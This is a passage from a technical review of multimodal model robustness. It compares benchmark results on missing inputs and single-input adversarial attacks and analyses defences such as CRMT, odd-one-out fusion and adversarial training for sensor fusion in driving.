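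A correlation this high makes the angle a useful warning sign, but it does not show that rotation causes the dependence loss. One reason is that the total loss includes the information loss. A layer that learns to use images well will probably rotate, and the model will lose accuracy when the images are missing, even if it handles the remaining text perfectly. Correlating the angles with U − M alone would be a more direct test.

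The amount of training could also produce the correlation. SNLI-VE has 353,482 training examples, Hateful Memes 8,500 and IU-XRay 2,928. Even with fewer passes through the data, a model could train on about 17 times as many examples for SNLI-VE as for Hateful Memes, so its weights could move further from those of the text-only model. SNLI-VE also had the largest average loss, 9.1 points, compared with 3.1 on IU-XRay and 2.0 on Hateful Memes.

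A second diagnostic has a similar weakness. At each layer, Sui and colleagues drew a line between the average features of the two classes and measured how far each sample lay on the wrong side of the midpoint. Samples that the model misclassified lay further on the wrong side, including in the interaction layers. But they had grouped the samples by the model's final answer, so any layer that influences that answer should show a difference. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, the difference was already 0.46 in the text features before the model combined them with the image features, and between 0.37 and 0.41 in the interaction layers. Many of the errors may therefore start with text that is misleading on its own.

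Changing the weights gives better evidence of cause than either measurement. When Sui and colleagues rotated one layer of the cross-attention model most of the way towards its text-only counterpart, the score without images rose from 66.35 to 74.41. The same kind of edit raised BLIP-2's score by only 0.01, although that model had lost 11 points. Rotation in a single layer seems to account for part of the loss in some models and almost none in others.

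### Whole channels and gaps in medical signals

Text and images contain very different information, but many medical sensors record closely related signals, so when one is missing, the others may replace more of what is lost. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine datasets of physiological signals and clinical records, including heart and brain recordings, wearable sensor data and intensive care data.

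In one test, each channel had a 20 or 50 per cent chance of being missing. A channel is usually a single signal, such as one of the twelve leads of an electrocardiogram, so losing one is often a smaller failure than losing a modality. In the other test, every channel was present but had gaps covering 20 or 50 per cent of its length. The models were trained with the same kind and rate of missing data as in the test. Their losses should therefore include less dependence loss than those Sui and colleagues measured, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

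Losing whole channels did more damage than gaps on seven of the nine datasets. The difference was greatest on the intensive care dataset MIMIC-IV, where the test removes entire streams of data such as clinical notes or images. Removing them at the 50 per cent rate lowered AUROC by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for gaps. On the electrocardiograms in PTB-XL, missing channels lowered it by 4.1 points and gaps by 3.7. All twelve leads record the same heart, and the gaps fall at different times in different leads, so the other leads can help make up for the missing data in both tests.

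AUROC can understate these losses. When half of the data from the brain and other signals in Sleep-EDF was missing, the Maestro model's AUROC fell from 97.1 to 89.3, but its F1 score for classifying sleep stages fell from 69.8 to 44.3. The model could still rank the samples fairly well, but it assigned many more to the wrong class.

Zheng and colleagues sort the models into three families. Channel-independent models process each channel separately before combining them. Shared-specific models separate the features that inputs share from those specific to each. Mixture-of-experts models send inputs through different specialised subnetworks. This table shows AUROC averaged over all datasets and both kinds of missing data.

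| Model | Family | Parameters (millions) | Complete data | Missing data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShaSpec | Shared-specific | 2.3 | 79.9 | 78.7 | −1.2 |
| MIRA | Channel-independent | 30.0 | 79.8 | 77.6 | −2.2 |
| CLIMB | Channel-independent | 9.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | −2.2 |
| Flex-MoE | Mixture of experts | 1.5 | 78.2 | 75.3 | −2.8 |
| Maestro | Mixture of experts | 1.0 | 85.6 | 82.5 | −3.1 |
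| FuseMoE | Mixture of experts | 67.6–805.7 | 77.7 | 72.9 | −4.9 |

When whole channels were missing, the mixture-of-experts family lost the most in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and rate. Both exceptions were on WESAD, which has only two channels. When the channels had gaps instead, this family lost the most in 11 of the 18 combinations.

These results do not show that mixtures of experts are a poor choice. Maestro lost more than most models but still had the highest average score on incomplete data. MIRA also contains a mixture of experts, but Zheng and colleagues class it as channel-independent, so comparing the families does not isolate the effect of using a mixture of experts. A model can also lose little because it already performed poorly. On the intensive-care dataset Challenge-2012, ShaSpec's AUROC rose from 61.0 to 64.5 when 20 per cent of the channels were missing, but its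 F1 score was zero. Zheng and colleagues report that several runs on this dataset collapsed.

Another of their tests resembles a failure that the designers did not foresee, because channels were missing only at test time. Three models were trained on PTB-XL and then classified electrocardiograms from another dataset, Chapman-Shaoxing, with half of the channels missing. CLIMB lost 3.3 points, ShaSpec 1.3 and Flex-MoE 7.1, compared with 1.4, 0.6 and 4.6 when the same models were trained directly on Chapman-Shaoxing with missing channels. The change of dataset may explain some of the difference, but the smaller losses are also consistent with training on missing data reducing the dependence loss.

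### Does model size matter?

*MuteBench* gives two different correlations between parameter count and robustness. Zheng and colleagues cite one, −0.03, to conclude that size alone is unrelated to robustness. The other is −0.60, which would mean that larger models tend to be less robust.

Across the six models in the table, the rank correlation between size and score on missing data is exactly −0.60. The rank correlation between size and change in score is close to zero (−0.03 if MIRA lost very slightly less than CLIMB). Larger models tended to score lower on incomplete data, but they did not consistently lose more when data went missing.

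Neither correlation is strong evidence, because both appear to rest on only six models, although the paper mentions 657 observations. With six models, a correlation at least as strong as −0.60 would arise by chance more than one time in five. FuseMoE, the largest model and the one that lost most, also strongly influences the results. In a regression that already included model family, size explained a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in robustness, but nothing further once Zheng and colleagues left out FuseMoE.

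### Why losing the words costs most

In sentiment analysis, the loss depends heavily on which input is partly missing. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed stretches of text, sound or video from clips in the CMU-MOSEI dataset. Their model rates each clip from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive).

When 40 per cent of the text was missing, the average error rose by between 0.017 and 0.029, depending on where the gap fell. Gaps in sound or video raised it by at most 0.002. In a version of the model without its separate text component, the average error was 0.801 with no text, compared with 0.611 with no sound and 0.604 with no video.

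A few words can determine a clip's sentiment. In one clip, a speaker described the difficulty of obtaining educational resources, but the phrase "really difficult for me" was missing from the text. The model's prediction changed from negative to positive, although parts of the audio and video were also missing.

Most of this loss is probably information loss. A version of the model trained on text alone had an average error of 0.601 across the tests with gaps, almost the same as the full version's 0.597, so sound and video added little even when present. MissMAC-Bench found a similar imbalance when it removed whole modalities. But Kong and colleagues did not report results for a model trained only on sound and video, which one would need to measure the dependence loss when text is missing.

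The model's input weights show some sign of dependence on text. A gate in the model receives the share of each input that is missing and is supposed to give more weight to the more reliable inputs. But as the missing share of the text rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the average weight on text rose slightly, from 0.531 to 0.548, instead of shifting to sound and video.

Missing words also reduce performance more than the main test suggests. Kong and colleagues removed the text after BERT had encoded it. BERT uses the whole sentence to encode each word, so the remaining words still contained information about the missing ones. With this method, gaps of 40 per cent in one or more inputs left the complete system's F1 score almost unchanged on the validation data, at 63.9 compared with 63.4 for complete clips. When the researchers deleted the words before encoding, as a real failure would, the score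 fell to 60.7.

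## Does robustness to attack carry over to missing inputs?

In the few experiments that allow a comparison, robustness to attack carries over only partly to missing inputs. Most studies test either attacks or missing inputs, and they use different models, so their results are hard to compare. Yang, Wei and colleagues ran both tests on the same classifiers, which use video and audio to identify 31 kinds of action in Kinetics-Sounds.

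### Both failures in the same classifiers

The table shows the percentage of clips identified correctly. The attacks use PGD and may change either input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.0. Gradient Blending also trains on each input separately. CRMT, the paper's proposed method, strengthens the input that the model would otherwise neglect.

| Training method | Clean | Video attacked | Video missing | Audio attacked | Audio missing |
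|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 61.6 | 48.0 | 11.0 | 23.0 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 65.6 | 48.3 | 15.7 | 43.0 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 63.2 | 48.2 | 36.9 | 26.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 68.2 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 59.1 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 69.8 | 54.7 | 46.4 | 62.6 |

With ordinary training, removing the video does more harm than attacking it, but attacking the audio does more harm than removing it. Removal only takes evidence away, while an attack can create evidence for a wrong label if its budget is large enough.

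Whether an attack or removal is worse can depend on the size of the attack, as the earlier worked example shows. "Dog barking" led "car horn" by 4, with the first input contributing 3 and the second 1, and their vulnerability indicators were 6 and 1. If the placeholder favours neither label, removing the first input lowers the lead by 3. An attack of size d on that input can lower the lead by up to 6d, so it can be worse than removal once d exceeds 0.5. For the second input, d has to exceed 1. At a budget of 0.7, an attack may therefore lower the lead more than removal would for the first input, but not for the second.

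In general, an attack can do more damage than removal when d exceeds ζ/τ, the input's margin divided by its sensitivity. The weight c that the classifier gives the input cancels out because it multiplies both kinds of damage equally. Modality preference can therefore explain why attacking or removing audio hurts this model more than attacking or removing video, but not why attacking audio is worse than removing it.

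A test on Food-101 fits this account. The classifier's accuracy was 82.2 per cent with both photograph and text, 5.0 per cent without the text, and 78.3 per cent without the photograph, so it depended much less on the photograph. Yet attacking the photograph reduced accuracy more than removing it did, to 72.8 per cent.

Whether the attack or removal does more harm also depends on the attack size. A Euclidean change of 1.0 spread evenly over an image of 150,000 values alters each value by only 0.0026, so a larger budget might have made the video attack worse than removal. Yang, Wei and colleagues do not state which placeholder they used, which could affect the removal result.

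### Is a missing input a kind of attack?

Robustness to attack usually does not carry over to missing inputs, because the placeholder for a missing input tends to lie far outside the attacker's budget. For example, an image of zeros is at a Euclidean distance of about 194 from a grey image of 150,000 values, all equal to 0.5. A guarantee for changes of up to 1.0 does not cover that placeholder. Good performance with the placeholder also does not guarantee robustness to small changes in the real image.

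Without a budget, robustness to attack implies robustness to zeroed inputs, but not the reverse. The attacker may replace the input with zeros, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot be higher than accuracy with zeros. *SAGG* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a definition of this kind, in which a corrupted input may be any function of the original, including zero or the original plus noise. A learned placeholder vector can still fall outside this definition, because there may be no image or recording that produces it.

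Some tests fall between an attack and a missing input. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaces whole inputs with content from other items. This gives the model false evidence with no limit on the size of the change, but does not involve a search for the most harmful replacement. When two of three inputs were replaced, human annotators thought declining to answer was appropriate in at most 4 per cent of cases, because the remaining input usually settled the question. In the visual question test by Sui and colleagues, wrong pictures did no more harm than missing ones. False content can evidently be fairly harmless if nobody chose it to mislead the model.

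### Does one defence cover both?

Adversarial training on Kinetics-Sounds raised accuracy under the audio attack from 11.0 to 36.9 per cent, but accuracy without audio only from 23.0 to 26.2 per cent. Gradient Blending reached 15.7 per cent under attack and 43.0 per cent without audio, so the two methods rank in opposite order on the two tests.

A likely reason is that the two methods change different parts of the model. Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in the audio, and it can do this without making the classifier learn more from the video. Gradient Blending improves what the model learns from video but leaves the audio nearly as easy to attack.

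CRMT helped both under the audio attack and when audio was missing. Combining it with adversarial training helped further, raising the scores to 46.4 per cent under the attack and 62.6 per cent without audio. Most of the improvement without audio came from CRMT, which reached 59.1 per cent on its own. The ordinary model had left much of the information in the video unused, since the combined method scored almost as high with video alone as the ordinary model did with both inputs.

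These gains may not extend to other models. With a transformer as the audio encoder, CRMT raised accuracy without audio by only 8.4 points, from 27.0 to 35.4 per cent. In a network whose encoders exchange features midway, it raised accuracy without audio from 20.3 to 31.7 per cent, but accuracy under an attack on both inputs rose only from 32.1 to 33.6 per cent. On Food-101, accuracy without text rose only from 5.0 to 7.6 per cent. The separate results for attacks on video and audio come mainly from one dataset and one attack size, and other models tested on that dataset were more vulnerable to attacks on video.

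Methods designed for missing inputs also offer uneven protection. Yang, Wei and colleagues tested two of them, UME-MMA and RMTL, which scored 46.7 and 29.9 per cent without audio. Under an attack on both inputs with a budget of 0.5, RMTL did better, scoring 34.5 per cent against 31.3 per cent for UME-MMA. Both beat the ordinary model, which scored 26.8 per cent.

### Noise and missing inputs in the same study

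Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test models on missing inputs and random noise, but not on deliberate attacks. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, 2026) predicted deaths within 48 hours from four kinds of hospital data. Compared with ordinary early fusion, modality dropout, which removes inputs at random during training, raised AUROC on incomplete data from 75.4 to 77.5. On corrupted data it raised AUROC by 0.3 points, about as much as on clean data. Training for missing inputs therefore gave little or no extra protection against noise.

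Zhang and Zhang corrupted one input in half of the samples, either by adding noise or by setting it to zero. Their method, SAGG, tries to detect and exclude corrupted training samples. On Kinetics-Sounds, it scored 77.9 per cent with no added corruption, 73.5 per cent with noisy audio and 70.2 per cent with missing audio. On UCF-101, which combines video frames with motion maps, it scored slightly lower with noisy motion maps (76.5 per cent) than with missing ones (77.2 per cent). SAGG beat ten other methods in every condition, but it is unclear from the paper whether the test samples were also corrupted.

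In *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) degraded inputs only at test time. Their training method, DAGR, pulls the features of paired inputs together only when the distance between those features exceeds a set tolerance. On XRF55, a dataset of human activities recorded with radar, Wi-Fi and radio tags (RFID), DAGR generally lost accuracy more gradually than the baseline under both noise and missing data. The researchers also found that partly corrupted RFID data could do more harm than no RFID data.

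The RFID signal added little. One baseline model scored 90.1 per cent with all three inputs and 89.9 per cent without RFID, while another scored 90.5 per cent with RFID and 91.9 per cent without it. Removing such an input barely lowers the score, but noise in it can still cause wrong predictions.

Improving each encoder separately may help with both problems. *MER-DG* (2026) trains encoders to be more useful alone. On EPIC-Kitchens, it reports smaller performance drops than ordinary fusion, both with noisy features and with one encoder's output set to zero. But neither this study nor the other three searched for a worst-case change, so they do not show whether the same models would withstand an attack.

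### When is it better to discard a suspect input?

A system that detects an altered input can discard it and treat it as missing. Whether this helps depends on the model. In the Kinetics-Sounds results, discarding attacked audio would raise the ordinary model's accuracy from 11.0 to 23.0 per cent but lower the adversarially trained model's from 36.9 to 26.2 per cent. Discarding attacked video would make all five models in the table less accurate.

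False alarms matter too, because they remove clean inputs. Let F be accuracy on clean data, A accuracy under attack and M accuracy with the input missing. If an attacker alters a share p of the inputs, and the detector flags a share t of the altered inputs and a share f of the clean ones, discarding flagged inputs raises average accuracy only when

p × t × (M − A) > (1 − p) × f × (F − M)

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks on the audio and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean audio, with its errors spread evenly over the clips. For the ordinary model, discarding flagged audio would do more good than harm only if more than 16 per cent of the clips were attacked. For CRMT with adversarial training, the threshold is about 4.5 per cent, because wrongly discarding clean audio harms that model less.

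The remaining inputs must also be good enough to support a decision. The car detection experiment by Yang, Lin and colleagues is a favourable case, since the camera image and stereo map were almost enough without the lidar. The remaining inputs must be clean as well, an assumption that *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) challenges by studying coordinated attacks on a car's camera and lidar.

Detection may be the hardest requirement. SAGG flags an input if the size of its features is more than two standard deviations from a running average over all samples. A small attack could change what the features represent without making them unusually large or small. The rule also works poorly when corruption is frequent because, by Chebyshev's inequality, no more than a quarter of any set of values can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. If half of the audio inputs are corrupted, at least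 half of the corrupted ones must therefore pass the test once the running averages have settled.

Palo and colleagues reduce an input's influence gradually instead. Each input has a precision P, which is high when its evidence is specific, and a reliability weight r between 0 and 1. With two inputs, the influence of the first is

r₁P₁ / (1 + r₁P₁ + r₂P₂)

If both precisions are 4 and both weights are 1, each input has an influence of 0.44. Reducing the first input's weight, r₁, to 0.1 lowers its influence to 0.07, and at 0 the input would have no effect, as if it were missing. But the model learns r only through its predictions, which depend on the product of weight and precision, rP, so r need not measure the quality of the input. In the tests, the weights' response varied between inputs, and the weights failed under severe corruption.

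Comparing sensors with each other has a similar problem. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies mirrors that create false lidar readings or hide real objects. A lidar reading with no match in the camera image may indicate such an attack or just a poor image in low light.

Altering the video lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 2.7 points, whereas removing the video lowered it by 16.3. An attacker who could trigger a false alarm in a detector might therefore do more damage by getting the system to discard the video than by misleading the classifier directly.

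### When an attacker removes the input

Attackers can also block an input. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) lists jamming, in which strong lasers blind a lidar sensor, among the threats to self-driving cars. In other settings, the attacker may only have to leave an input out, for example by uploading a video without its soundtrack. Leaving an input out requires no knowledge of the model's gradients and has no perturbation budget.

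Some attacks remove only the part of an input that matters. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes one that removes the lidar points of a real obstacle. The rest of the scan still arrives, so the system may not detect the gap. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, the system can then miss the obstacle if lidar dominates the fusion step. Random gaps of the same size would usually fall elsewhere in the scene.

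Most tests with missing inputs do not represent an attacker who chooses which inputs to remove. *ShapKO* (2026), for example, removes inputs during training without regard to the sample or its label, while an attacker could take both into account. In *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026), every method faces the same random pattern of missing inputs. This makes the comparison fair, but an attacker would choose a different pattern for each model.

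Even security research removes inputs at random. *FMA-Net* (2026) distinguishes real faces from fakes using colour, infrared and depth images. In its tests, the colour image is always present, while infrared and depth are missing at random. An impostor holding up a photograph would have reason to block the depth sensor in particular, since it can show that the photograph is flat.

Missing inputs can lower accuracy much more when an attacker chooses them than when they are lost at random. If 10 per cent of the Kinetics-Sounds clips lost their audio at random, the ordinary model's expected accuracy would fall from 64.3 to 60.2 per cent. An attacker who removed the audio from the same share of clips, choosing only those the model would then get wrong, could reduce it to 54.3 per cent.

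If every clip lost one input, CRMT with adversarial training would score 58.7 per cent on average when video and audio were equally likely to be missing, and 54.7 per cent when an attacker always removed the video. If the attacker could choose which input to remove from each clip, accuracy could be anywhere from 17.3 to 54.7 per cent, depending on how many clips the model gets right both without video and without audio. A tester can measure this without gradients by running each clip with every permitted combination of inputs and counting it as correct only if the model is right every time. Three inputs give only seven combinations.

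## Can training and fusion design withstand a uni-modal attack?

Better training and a different fusion step can restore much of the accuracy that an undefended classifier loses to a uni-modal attack, though how much varies greatly between tasks. Some defences try to exclude the altered input. Others train the model on attacked examples, strengthen the inputs it would otherwise underuse, or make it less sensitive to small changes.

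### Finding the input that disagrees

If an attacker alters one of three inputs, the other two should still be consistent. Odd-one-out fusion, a defence by Yang, Lin and colleagues, looks for the input that is inconsistent with the others and gives it less influence. It starts from a classifier trained on clean data, keeps the encoders fixed and changes only the fusion step.

A small network, the odd-one-out network, receives the features z of all k inputs and produces k + 1 probabilities. The first k are the probabilities that each particular input is the altered one, and the last is the probability that every input is clean. If o stands for this network, its training loss is the average over the data of

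−log o(z)ₖ₊₁ − [log o(z⁽¹⁾)₁ + … + log o(z⁽ᵏ⁾)ₖ]

where z⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same set of features after an attack on input i. The loss is small when the network recognises the clean set as clean and picks out the altered input in each of the other sets.

The probabilities then serve as weights for k + 1 small fusion networks, or branches. Branch eᵢ combines every input except input i, and the last branch combines them all:

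output = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + … + oₖ₊₁eₖ₊₁

Suppose a clip has frames, motion maps and sound, and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the sound being altered and 0.1 to all three inputs being clean. The branch without sound gets a weight of 0.9, but the altered sound still has some influence through the branch that uses all three inputs, which gets a weight of 0.1. Only one of the four branches leaves out the sound, so a wrong prediction lets the attack through.

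Each training step uses a clean example and k attacked versions of it, each with one input altered. The new parts learn from the loss above and from the ordinary classification loss on all k + 1 versions. The attacks are adaptive because they follow the gradient through the whole defended model, including the odd-one-out network.

One column of the table shows how often the odd-one-out network identified the altered input, which random guessing would do 25 per cent of the time. The other columns show performance under attack, measured as the percentage of correct actions or two-class sentiment labels, and as average precision for cars. The researchers also trained the gating defence on attacked examples. For the "random" column, they replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one.

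| Task | Attacked input | Identified (%) | Gating | Random | Odd-one-out | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Frames | 73.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Kitchen actions | Motion | 88.6 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Kitchen actions | Sound | 84.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars | Camera image | 93.5 | 57.2 | 17.9 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars | Lidar depth | 98.2 | 46.5 | 1.8 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
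| Cars | Stereo depth | 98.0 | 41.6 | 1.1 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Sentiment | Sound | 95.3 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Sentiment | Video | 91.2 | 64.2 | 61.7 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Sentiment | Text | 86.4 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

On kitchen actions, the undefended model scored zero under every attack, while odd-one-out fusion came within 1.7 to 5.1 points of the oracle, a model trained without the attacked input. Yang, Lin and colleagues say their results are within 20 per cent of the oracle's, but the shortfall is 23 per cent when the kitchen frames are attacked.

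With the random network, the defence hardly works on kitchen actions and cars, so there it depends on a good guess about which input is altered. On sentiment, the model with the random network did almost as well as the one with the trained network against attacks on text, and slightly better against attacks on sound. Much of the gain on sentiment must therefore come from training the fusion step on attacked examples, whether or not the network finds the altered input.

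The network does best when the clean inputs share a lot of information. The camera image and the two depth maps show the same cars, so an altered input stands out. Kitchen frames, motion and sound are more complementary, so two clean inputs may have little in common. The network also wrongly flagged an input in 33.2 per cent of clean kitchen clips, compared with 3.8 per cent of clean driving scenes. These false alarms did not lower accuracy on clean kitchen clips, probably because the model can usually classify a clip correctly without any one of its inputs.

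On kitchen actions, a network that compared the predictions of separate unimodal models instead of features identified the altered input only 41 to 55 per cent of the time, and its accuracy under attack fell to between 13.1 and 16.7 per cent. Features evidently contain useful context that is missing from the final class scores.

The defence also worked when the attack changed the encoders' outputs directly, with accuracy on kitchen actions between 20.8 and 23.5 per cent. This supports the claim that the fusion step itself had become more robust. But all these attacks were digital, and each altered only one input. An attacker who altered two inputs so that they agreed with each other could make the clean one seem inconsistent with the others.

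### Why two inputs are not enough

With only two inputs, a disagreement between them does not show which one is wrong. Suppose the frames look like a barking dog and the soundtrack has the features of a car horn. An attack on the sound of a dog clip or on the frames of a car-horn clip could produce this pair. If the altered features perfectly imitate real ones, no network can tell the two cases apart. A third, clean input could settle the question if it carries information about the dog or the horn.

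Real attacks may leave traces in the features, so a network could sometimes identify an altered input from that input alone, but an adaptive attacker would try to avoid leaving them. Designers of a system with two inputs can also decide in advance to trust the one that is harder to attack, as in the biometric fusion rules, but this protects only against attacks on the other input.

### Adversarial training on one sensor or both

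Adversarial training does not have to identify the altered input, so it also works with two. At each step, it attacks the current model and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked example. For a model with weights θ, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x₁ + δ₁, x₂ + δ₂; θ), y)

where the maximum is over all changes δ₁ and δ₂ within their budgets. Training on one channel sets the other change to zero.

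In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared the two options on detectors that combine a camera image with lidar. One detector merges the inputs at its first layer, and another merges learned features near the end. During training, image attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2 intensity levels, and lidar attacks could move each point by up to 0.3 metres. Some attacks could alter the whole input, while others could alter only the parts inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what a physical attack might do.

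Training against image attacks made the detectors much less accurate under lidar attacks. The early-fusion detector also did worse under image attacks than before this training, except when the attack was very strong. The late-fusion detector gained some protection, but only against attacks on the whole image. Training against lidar attacks gave clearer protection against attacks on the whole lidar input, but usually lowered the score under image attacks.

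Kim and Ghosh's linear model suggests one reason why protecting one sensor can make the other more vulnerable. If the model is trained with noise only in the camera, it puts all the weight for the shared information on the lidar, which makes lidar noise about twice as harmful as it would be with an even split. This shift cannot fully explain Wang and colleagues' results, because it should at least have helped against image attacks.

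The detectors' lower accuracy on clean data is another part of the explanation. On scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, training against whole-image attacks reduced the early-fusion detector's mean average precision from 36.1 to 20.0 out of 100. Wang and colleagues measure robustness by the score under attack, so some of the apparent loss of robustness to lidar attacks may just reflect the lower clean score. They also show a trained detector drawing a far too large box around a car, which suggests that the attacks had made it too cautious.

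Joint training on both channels did better, but they conclude that it improves robustness only slightly. The early-fusion detector became more robust than the original to attacks on the whole image or the whole lidar input. Late fusion remained worse than the original under image attacks, and every trained fusion model was worse under lidar attacks inside the car boxes. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) presents joint training as the countermeasure to these side effects, which makes it sound more effective than it was in the experiments.

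Training with attacks limited to car boxes usually worked better, even when the test attack could alter the whole input. It also caused a smaller drop in accuracy on clean data, as these scores from the KITTI driving dataset show.

| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 45.0 |
| Whole image | 41.1 | 40.3 |
| Image, inside car boxes | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Whole lidar input | 39.8 | 40.3 |
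| Lidar, inside car boxes | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| Both whole inputs | 42.4 | 40.5 |
| Both, inside car boxes | 44.6 | 42.8 |

Wang and colleagues report the scores under attack only as curves, so the side effect on the other sensor is hard to state precisely. The test sets were small, with 202 scenes from Waymo and 118 from KITTI. The training attacks took a single step, while the test attacks used multi-step PGD, so stronger training attacks might have given better results. For AVOD, another camera-lidar detector, adversarial training on one sensor slightly improved robustness on that sensor and lowered it on the other. Joint training protected AVOD's camera input far better than lidar-only training did, and protected its lidar input about as well.

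### Strengthening the neglected input

Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) deals with modality preference directly. In the linear classifier from the worked example, a weight vector affects both how well an input separates the classes and how much influence the input has. An attempt to improve one can therefore undo the other. Yang, Wei and colleagues separate the two by giving each input a set of class vectors, one per class, that all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If sₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the product of input m's features with its vector for class k, the classifier's score for that class is

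aₖ⁽¹⁾sₖ⁽¹⁾ + aₖ⁽²⁾sₖ⁽²⁾ + bₖ

where b is a constant and the weights a control the influence of each input. Since the class vectors all have the same length, they cannot give an input more influence by growing. The design requires each encoder to produce at least as many features as there are classes, because otherwise there is no room for enough vectors at right angles.

Training then has two steps. The first trains the whole model with the usual loss plus a term that enlarges the smallest margin. For a clip with correct label y, this term is

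log Σₘ [Σ exp(sₖ⁽ᵐ⁾) / exp(s_y⁽ᵐ⁾)]

where the inner sum covers all wrong labels k. Suppose there are only two labels, and the correct one leads by 3 on the sound and by 0.5 on the frames. The ratios are e⁻³ = 0.05 and e⁻⁰·⁵ = 0.61, so about 92 per cent of the gradient of this term goes to the frames. The frames therefore keep receiving a strong signal, unlike in ordinary joint training.

The second step freezes the encoders and class vectors and adjusts only the weights a, to raise the average lower bound on the change an attacker needs. The simpler bound from the worked example shows how much this can achieve. The two inputs there had margins of 1.5 and 1, sensitivities of 3 and 1, and integration factors of 2 and 1, which gave a bound of 0.66 for a joint attack. With factors of 1 and 6 instead, the bound is

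(1 × 1.5 + 6 × 1) / √((1 × 3)² + (6 × 1)²) = 7.5 / 6.7 = 1.12

The smaller of the two bounds for an attack on one input also rises, from 0.67 to 1.25. The encoders are unchanged, but the decision now relies mainly on the input that is harder to alter. This could lower accuracy on clips where that input is uninformative, because the second step accounts only for the bound.

The comparison with missing inputs showed that CRMT greatly improved the results for each input on Kinetics-Sounds. The next table gives the percentage accuracy on clean data and under a PGD attack that changes both inputs by a total Euclidean distance of up to 0.5.

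| Training method | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Attacked | UCF-101, clean | Attacked | VGGSound, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 26.8 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 5.6 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 34.4 | 78.4 | 20.5 | 52.9 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 50.7 | 72.8 | 59.8 | 50.9 | 40.9 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 46.8 | 78.9 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 12.4 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 41.4 |

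On Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT trained without attacked examples did nearly as well as adversarial training, and combining the two was 9.5 points better than adversarial training alone. On the other two datasets, adding CRMT to adversarial training gained only about half a point. CRMT alone barely changed the result under attack on UCF-101, although it raised clean accuracy by 4.7 points. The protection on those two datasets therefore comes almost entirely from training on attacked examples.

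Gradient Blending also helps a classifier learn more from each input. On UCF-101, it raised clean accuracy but cut accuracy under attack by more than half, so learning more from each input alone does not make a classifier robust.

The gains were also smaller in a transformer that mixes sound and visual tokens. On VGGSound, its accuracy rose from 32.6 to 34.0 per cent under a joint attack and by 0.9 points when only the sound was attacked, but fell by 0.3 points when only the frames were attacked. Yang, Wei and colleagues used only the first step of CRMT here, because the second relies on a bound that assumes separate encoders. A transformer pretrained on images improved more on Kinetics-Sounds, where accuracy under a joint attack rose from 8.7 to 20.8 per cent.

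With three inputs from UCF-101 and no pretraining, CRMT raised clean accuracy from 44.9 to 56.4 per cent, but it raised accuracy under a joint attack only from 39.6 to 43.1 per cent. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points with CRMT, compared with 5.3 points without it.

### Penalising sensitivity to each input

VARMAT, the method in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, adds a penalty to adversarial training that depends on how strongly the loss reacts to each input. It works with encoded features. If xₘ now stands for the features of input m, the attacker may change them by λ times their size, ‖xₘ‖. For a small change in the most harmful direction, the loss rises by about

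λ × ‖∇ₘL‖ × ‖xₘ‖

where ∇ₘL is the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. The product of gradient size and feature size is the paper's estimate of vulnerability.

Penalising the whole product would give the model an easy way to cheat. It could shrink the features, which shrinks the budget of any attack defined relative to them, without becoming robust to changes in the original inputs. VARMAT therefore penalises only the gradient, by adding

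β × (‖∇₁L‖ + ‖∇₂L‖ + …)

to the training loss. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

With this change, the penalty no longer follows the estimate exactly. If the sound has a gradient of 2 and a feature size of 5, and the frames have a gradient of 4 and a feature size of 1, the sound is more vulnerable (10 against 4) but contributes less to the penalty. Rescaling can also lower the penalty without making the model more robust. If an encoder doubled its features and the next layer halved its weights, the predictions would stay the same and the gradient would halve, but the attacker's budget would double.

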